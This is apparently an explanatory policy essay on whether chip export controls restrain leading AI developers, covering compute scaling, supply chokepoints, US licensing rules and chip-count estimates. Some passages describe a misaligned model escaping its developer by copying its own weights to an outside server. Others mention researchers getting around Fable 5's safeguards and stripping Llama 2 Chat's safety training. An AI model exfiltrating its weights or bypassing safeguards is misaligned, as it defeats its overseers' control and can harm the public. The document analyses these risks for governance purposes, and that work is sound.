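# Do Chip Controls Restrain the Developers Most Likely to Build Misaligned AI?

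## The argument and the background it needs

Chip controls are government rules that limit who can get the most advanced AI chips. Most are export controls, laws that ban sales of a product to foreign buyers or require a license for them. The United States introduced the best-known set in October 2022, mainly targeting China. To the extent that these rules work, it is because very few companies can make the chips, so a buyer they refuse has almost no other supplier.

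Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI see chip controls as more than trade policy. If every dangerous system needs chips, and governments can cut off chips, then governments seem able to prevent the whole problem. But the companies building the most capable systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and the controls still let them buy chips. If an AI system ever escapes human control, one of those three is a likely place for it to happen, so it is far from obvious that chip controls do much to reduce that danger.

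### Why advanced AI needs so many chips

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A modern system is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the network predicts its data well. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and a bigger network or more data requires more of it.

Developers pay for more compute because the results are fairly predictable. The error on the training task, *L*, falls with compute, *C*, roughly as *L* ∝ *C*^(−*b*), where *b* is a small positive number. Cutting the error by a given fraction therefore means multiplying compute by the same factor each time. These "scaling laws" are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which sometimes appear suddenly.

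Developers' spending on chips is growing quickly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

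Running a finished model also takes compute, and across all users it takes more than training does. But a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, so a modest organisation that obtained a frontier model's weights could run it without the industrial-scale resources needed to build one.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest.

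Making a chip from the design requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial machines that use it, as Lahiri (2026) reported in *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older equipment might also work, but much less efficiently.

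ASML sells to the companies that run chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant contract manufacturer of the most advanced chips, with about 90% of that market in 2020. Samsung had the rest.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung earned $8.7 billion in revenue from this memory in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a single base with very short, dense wiring.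 TSMC leads in this step too.

The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own little compute and rent almost all they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

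A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. The AI chip industry has several in a row. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, compares the industry with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

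### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute a better point of control for governments than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large training runs are detectable because they use tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings the size of several football fields, and as much electricity as a town. The world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). However, a satellite can find a data centre without revealing what runs inside it, and a determined government could put one underground.

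Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, and the owner can always disconnect the customer. Ideas are harder to restrict. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, whereas a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's.

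Computing power can be measured, since an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from company accounts and analysts' reports, and their high estimates are typically twice their low ones. A regulator with access to the sellers' records could count chips much more accurately.

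Finally, supply is concentrated, and it is slow to expand. A country that loses access cannot simply order a second ASML into existence.

All four hold best at the largest scale. Algorithms improve every year, so matching last year's best model takes less compute than building it did, but building this year's best model takes more. As long as larger scale keeps producing better models, chip controls will get steadily worse at stopping developers who want to match older models but remain useful against those who want to be first. This is a problem for a policy that concentrates on developers who are behind.

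Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper. There is little reason for suspicion on this point, because the reasoning implies that governments could regulate OpenAI.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Controlling the chip chokepoint appears to address several AI threats at once. A terrorist getting help with a pathogen, a government building an overwhelming cyberweapon, and a system escaping its makers' control all seem to require a very capable model, which in turn requires chips. Governments could therefore restrict chips without agreeing on which threat is the most serious or waiting for researchers to learn how to make AI reliably safe.

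The trouble with this picture is that the threats differ in *whose* chips matter.

On the misuse route, people deliberately use AI to do great harm. The danger depends on who has the technology and what they want, so keeping chips from people one distrusts is at least the right sort of remedy. But some dangerous models may need too little compute for chip controls to stop them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4, and a dangerous specialist model could need just as little. Finished models also reach people who didn't train them. Researchers needed only $200 and a single chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

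Catastrophe through misalignment doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and the catastrophe comes when a capable misaligned system escapes human control. The risk depends on how capable the system is and how well its developers have shaped and contained it, not on their nationality or good intentions.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that a model with unintended goals could be dangerous while only its developer is using it, and perhaps more dangerous then, because it may have easier access to private code and to its own weights inside the company. If it copied those weights to an outside server, it would have escaped. Rules about what may cross a border do not prevent harm from a system that goes wrong inside the company that trained it.

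### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on present controls runs as follows.

1. Present chip controls bind laggards, the states, companies and groups whose best models trail the frontier.
2. Present chip controls do not bind leaders, the developers whose models are among the most capable in existence.
3. A misaligned system able to cause a catastrophe will probably appear first at a leader.
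4. So present chip controls do not directly block the misalignment route.

Here, a control "binds" an actor if it changes what the actor does. A limit that a company would never have reached does not bind it, however strict the legal text is.

The conclusion needs only the second and third steps. If the controls leave leaders alone, and the danger will probably come from leaders, the conclusion holds whether or not China is short of chips. The claim about laggards matters for the main reply to the argument, which is that holding rivals back gives the leaders time to be careful. If the controls don't slow the rivals, they don't give the leaders that time either. Because the danger will probably, but not certainly, come from a leader, the controls might still directly stop a laggard that would otherwise have been the first to build the dangerous system.

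Legal texts show who needs a licence, so they are the natural place to start testing the first two steps. They aren't sufficient evidence, because smugglers ignore them and a licensed buyer may get every chip it asks for. Chip counts show whether laggards actually go short and whether leaders keep growing. A leader that waits months for chips or a power connection is limited by a shortage, which is not a control and was not designed for safety.

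The third step is the one most likely to pass without scrutiny. Leaders get to any given level of capability first, more or less by definition, and comparisons of models can show by how much. It does not follow that they will be the first to get there with a *misaligned* system. Suppose there is one leader and one laggard, and the leader always reaches the dangerous level first. Let *p* be the chance that the leader's system is misaligned at that level, and *q* the chance that the laggard's is. If the two chances are independent, the first misaligned system comes from the leader with probability *p* and from the laggard with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The leader is the likelier source whenever

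*p* > (1 − *p*)*q*.

If the leader and the laggard are equally careful and neither is perfect, the leader is always the more likely source of misaligned AI. This is true even if the laggard is certain to fail, as long as the leader's chance of failure is above one half. But if the leader has a one-in-ten chance of failure and the laggard has an even chance, the laggard is the more likely source, by 45 to 10.

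This model is crude. Among other things, it ignores the chance that a leader's well-behaved system would help contain the laggard's bad one. But it shows that someone who rejects the third step has to believe that leaders are more careful than laggards, and careful enough to succeed more often than not. How big the gap must be depends on how common failure is. If the leader fails 5% of the time, a laggard that fails 6% of the time is already the likelier source. If the leader fails 40% of the time, the laggard has to fail more than two-thirds of the time to be the likelier source. Records of whose systems have misbehaved, and how, are evidence of how careful each side is, while a ranking by capability is not.

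### What the chokepoint could do, and where policy points it

Discussions of chips confuse the physical question of whom governments could cut off with the political question of whom they have chosen to cut off.

Chip controls could physically reach almost every frontier developer. Google designs its own processors but relies on outside factories to make them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are further down the same supply chain. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures that would affect all three, such as a legal limit on the number of AI chips made each year, or a public reserve that buys chips and releases them at a chosen pace. They do not recommend either measure outright, and they list serious drawbacks.

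The political answer is much narrower. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes the American export controls as an attempt to undercut Chinese access to leading-edge AI. Export controls can hardly restrict sales between American companies, because those sales are not exports.

Confusing the two questions leads some enthusiasts to see that the chokepoint could stop any developer and credit today's controls with protection against runaway AI that they were never designed to provide. It also leads some sceptics to conclude that controlling chips could never restrain the leaders, because today's controls stop only foreigners. The numbered argument is about current policy. Its second step would no longer hold if a government put a real limit on the leaders' compute, even with the same factories and machines.

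### Direct and indirect effects

The word "directly" in the conclusion distinguishes limits on a developer from limits on its rivals. A cap on the compute that OpenAI may use would constrain OpenAI directly. A ban on chip sales to a Chinese company affects OpenAI only through competition, and only if OpenAI behaves differently once its rival has fallen back.

For that to make anyone safer, the ban has to slow the rival, and the leader has to notice that it has more time. The leader then has to spend that time on safety, which people in the field call burning a lead, rather than on pulling further ahead, and the extra safety work has to succeed. This could happen. Sastry and colleagues note that slowing down unilaterally may achieve little in a competitive field, since others need not follow. A leader with nobody close behind has less reason to fear that. Formal models of races can show under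 what conditions a longer lead produces more caution, and what companies and governments have done with the lead they already have can show whether those conditions hold.

Chip controls can also do harm indirectly. Chips are scarce, so those that Chinese buyers are barred from getting can go to a leading American developer, which then moves faster. A country that loses access also has a stronger motive to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, no government will be able to use the chokepoint later to restrict all developers.

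## What the rules say: who needs a licence and who is exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules on chip exports. A typical rule lists the products it covers, the buyers or destinations that require a licence, and the exceptions. Some rules carry a "presumption of denial", meaning the Bureau will normally refuse an application. Others offer "case-by-case" review, in which the Bureau may approve or refuse it.

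As written, the rules support the first two steps of the argument. Laggards have to apply for a licence under all of these rules, but none of the rules requires a licence to supply an American company's data centre in the United States.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to buyers in China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the Bureau changed the limits to cover these chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

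Whether a seller needs a licence depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A licence is required to supply any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement therefore also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai.

The "foreign direct product" rule applies American controls to foreign-made items, such as chips made in Taiwan, if American technology helped to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened the rule in December 2024. A month later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put more of the burden on chip factories. If a designer without the Bureau's approval orders an advanced chip, the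 factory must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is good evidence otherwise.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to ration advanced chips across most of the world through its AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely. China, Russia and other embargoed countries remained barred from buying them. Every other country got a quota of roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data centres that met security standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

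This rule came closer than any other chip rule to constraining the leaders' suppliers. An American cloud company that wanted a general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its controlled computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. But both limits concerned only location, so a company could meet them by building more at home, where the rule set no cap.

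The rule also covered leading developers' models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists new controls on closed model weights, meaning weights the developer has not published. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest such models, but not to train them.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, but nobody enforced it.

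### Reopening sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

A larger change came on 15 January 2026 for the H200, a much stronger chip. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review under strict conditions. Sellers still need a licence but now have a reasonable hope of getting one.

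*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The smaller gap applies only if Chinese buyers can get the H200, which requires the Bureau to grant the licences and China to let its companies use the chips.

The conditions seem designed to protect the supply of chips to American users. According to the notice in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that there is enough of the product in the United States, and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better products for American users. The law firm Pillsbury adds that total shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The limit therefore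 rises as the seller's US shipments grow.

To prevent diversion, the rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the Chinese buyer to have procedures that keep out unauthorised remote users. None of these conditions imposes a requirement on American developers. The rule clearly shows the asymmetry in chip controls, because it loosens the limit on lagging Chinese developers while guaranteeing the leaders' supply.

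### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could rent one abroad. The chip stayed in Malaysia or Thailand, and the company received only the results. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network.

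The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close it. The government released the rule on 16 November and put it into force on the 19th. The rule has four main parts.

First, it creates a licence requirement based on what a data centre does with its chips. Anyone exporting advanced chips, or transferring them abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and also if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

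Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

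That is a small fraction of a frontier training run, so on paper the rule would apply to a Chinese developer long before it reached that scale. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but these would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one.

The second part covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that chips will end up with Chinese users. Advanced chips bound for any of these countries now need a licence, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The requirement does not apply if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to ship these chips to a Brazilian start-up, but not to a Microsoft data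 centre in Brazil if it files the reports.

The American exemption lifts the licence requirement for the five countries but not the one for supplying Chinese customers, so an American operator in Malaysia would still have to watch how much compute it rented to them. The rule limits whom American companies may serve abroad, but not how many chips they may own or rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Third, the rule gives Chinese chip designers fewer ways to persuade a manufacturer such as TSMC that an advanced chip is not restricted.

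Fourth, it formally rescinds the Diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights. This removes the main legal provision that singled out the leaders' own systems, although the Bureau notes that the rule "has never been enforced".

Data centres that already supplied large volumes of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rules also exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The Bureau judges that these do not pose the same threat to national security. That may be right, but the same chips could train a language model, and it is harder to check what a customer is running than to measure how much compute it rents.

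The Bureau of Industry and Security says it imposed the controls because it fears that foreign actors will use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. These are all forms of misuse, a risk for which sorting buyers by nationality makes sense. The bureau does not list the risk of a system escaping from its own developer.

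### Bills in Congress

The best-known chip bills would mostly extend the same pattern. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification and to report any found in the wrong place. This could make smuggling considerably harder. But the bill covers chips that leave the United States, so it would give the government no new information about domestic clusters, such as one in Texas.

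The GAIN AI Act would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. The certification in the H200 rule, issued a month later, has a similar effect. Giving American buyers priority increases the risk of misalignment because it helps the leading developers move faster.

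A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau explicit power over remote use of controlled products. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that it was still pending in June. The November rule partly avoids the need for the bill by attaching conditions to chip exports, so the Bureau does not have to treat renting out the chips as an export.

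### The letter about Mythos and Fable

Export controls have restricted a leading developer in one case. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a single model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before either model went to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

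Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the government privately notify a single company that it needs a licence, and it took effect at once. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the letter. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the demonstration on eight less capable models, all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but if the test was sound, the letter denied foreigners something they could already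 get from a less capable Chinese model.

Administration officials, by contrast, maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said that it didn't need their review.

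The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

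The government treated OpenAI similarly but less formally. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The letter constrained a leading developer, because Anthropic withdrew its best models worldwide and would not otherwise have done so. It also shows that Washington is sometimes willing to interrupt a leading American developer, in this case three days after a launch.

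The letter restricted who could use two finished models, but not Anthropic's access to chips. The company could still buy and rent compute, and its American employees could still use Mythos 5 internally and train its successor. The ban on foreign staff did affect work inside the company, but it excluded people by citizenship, and a misaligned model is no safer when only Americans use it. A developer that never released a model and let only its American staff use it would not have needed a licence.

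Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, make the related complaint that regulators focus on the terms on which companies release models and give too little attention to how companies deploy and contain them. They write mainly about the countries that lost access, which learned from the episode that Washington can withdraw a frontier model within days. The episode does not show that Washington had found a way to make such models safer to build.

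The legal basis is also shaky. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item, and that its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had placed remote access to software outside export controls. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has "released" to them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A future leading developer more willing to go to court than Anthropic might well win.

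Kessler seems to regard the letter as a standing threat. He told the committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which is an accurate description of what those tools can do.

### Enforcement

The Diffusion rule was written to restrict chip sales to most of the world from 2025, but it was not enforced. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), this let billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

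There are other reasons to doubt that the government has applied its rules vigorously. S&P Global reported that, as of July 2026, the Bureau had added nobody to its trade blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but that Commerce had not. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

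The November rule came out of this quarrel. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau to issue it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Commerce now has to decide on the licences.

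This uncertainty weakens only the first step of the argument, that the controls restrain laggards. If officials are lax, or if smugglers and overseas companies that rent out chips are resourceful, the controls restrain laggards less than the text of the rules suggests. The second step, that American leaders are exempt at home, is not weakened in the same way because an exemption doesn't need to be enforced. Stricter enforcement of these rules would not reduce the number of chips an American leader could get at home.

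## Counting chips: how supply is divided

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nobody keeps a public register of where it all went. Epoch AI has come closest to making one, with separate estimates of which countries the chips are in, which companies own them and which developers use them. The estimates don't match exactly, but they all put the United States far ahead of China, with a few companies holding most of the American chips.

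### Which countries the chips went to

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. The American share is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI bases these figures mainly on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can use trade records to trace most of the supply from there. Customs records are reliable for declared shipments but not for smuggled ones. They also show where a chip is but not who uses it, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would not count as Chinese.

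China has about 18% of the chips, as 何 notes, but only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

The United States also leads in counts of data centres. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest sites in Epoch AI's July 2026 list were Chinese. The list covers only about 27% of the world's working AI compute, so it is better evidence about giant sites than about national totals.

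Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

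### Who owns them

Customs records don't identify the final owner of a chip, so Epoch AI starts from the sellers' accounts to estimate ownership. Its *Methodology* describes how this works for Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices to calculate the number of chips sold. Nvidia also tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment.

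The count needs small corrections. For example, the biggest customers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip, so each dollar buys them 3% to 6% more chips than the average price would suggest.

Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times with slightly different inputs and reports the middle result, with a range that leaves out the top and bottom 5%. Google's own chips come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against reading too much into overlapping ranges. If the estimate of Nvidia's total sales is too high, every customer's figure is too high, but the ranking may still be right.

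By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The share estimated from the customs data is twice as large. Smuggling could explain the difference, because the 5% excludes chips that reached China illegally.

Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The range is wide, but its middle is well above the roughly 400,000 that Chinese customers had officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. Adding the smuggled chips to the 5% gives China between about 6.5% and 13% of the world total, a range that includes the customs figure of 10%.

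Other evidence of smuggling is consistent with Epoch AI's range. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher estimate, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing per gigawatt as OpenAI's did in 2025, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

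The controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, but less short than official sales suggest. These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What is left for everyone else

The five big American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the total, China's official share is 5%, the cloud company CoreWeave has about 4%, and Elon Musk's xAI has about 3%. These shares add up to 83%. The remaining 17% or so belongs to all other owners, including small cloud companies, national projects, universities and whoever bought the smuggled chips. Epoch AI does not fully break down this remainder or list universities separately.

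Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI", its term for projects that give a country outside the United States its own AI capacity, made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The customers were mainly in wealthy countries, namely Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

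A university or a start-up can rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, instead of buying its own. What it can get then depends on how much it can pay compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who uses them

For the argument about misalignment, who uses chips matters more than who owns them, because a developer can train a dangerous system on rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute.

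| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones, because the company has published how much electrical power its data centres can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into computing using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Google and Meta don't reveal how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses, so their ranges are wide. Part of the evidence on Anthropic comes from an internal OpenAI memo.

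OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. By the end, it was probably using more than all Chinese companies combined had openly bought. This strongly supports the second step of the argument, that current controls do not restrain the leading developers.

The five developers together had about 6 million H100-equivalents, which is less than half of the world's working compute according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, systems for images or biology, and software that chooses which ads and posts people see. The leading developers can therefore still bid for plenty of compute that others now use.

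### What China makes for itself

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. This happened partly because Nvidia's official sales there stopped for a time.

Huawei still makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. These two differences multiply to give a larger gap in total compute. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

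The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, reaches a similar figure using a different method. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even with those assumptions, Huawei's output would equal only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls while Huawei's production rises fivefold, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

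The Council blames manufacturing. Huawei's chips are made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot get the best equipment and is stuck on the 7-nanometre generation of technology. Memory is another weak point, because Chinese makers such as CXMT have almost none of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate.

H100-equivalents may also overstate China's share, because they count only peak speed, and running a model also depends on how fast a chip can move data and communicate with other chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the newest chips are in the United States, so the American advantage in running models is probably larger than the advantage in peak speed.

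Export controls cause only part of the Chinese shortfall. Chinese developers are also short of money, as Brookings, another think tank, observes. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion or so in one year, roughly nine times as much per company per year. Without the controls, Alibaba would no doubt buy more Nvidia chips, but it could not afford as many as Microsoft buys.

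### Thirty to one, or less than two to one

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the American advantage ranges from about 30 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1, depending on export policy. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, sets out these estimates.

The Institute projected how much compute the United States and China would each add during 2026. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1. If Washington also let Nvidia sell China the advanced chip that officials were then discussing, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1 (the essay's conclusion uses 1.7 to 1). In one scenario with very generous exports, China would add more than the United States.

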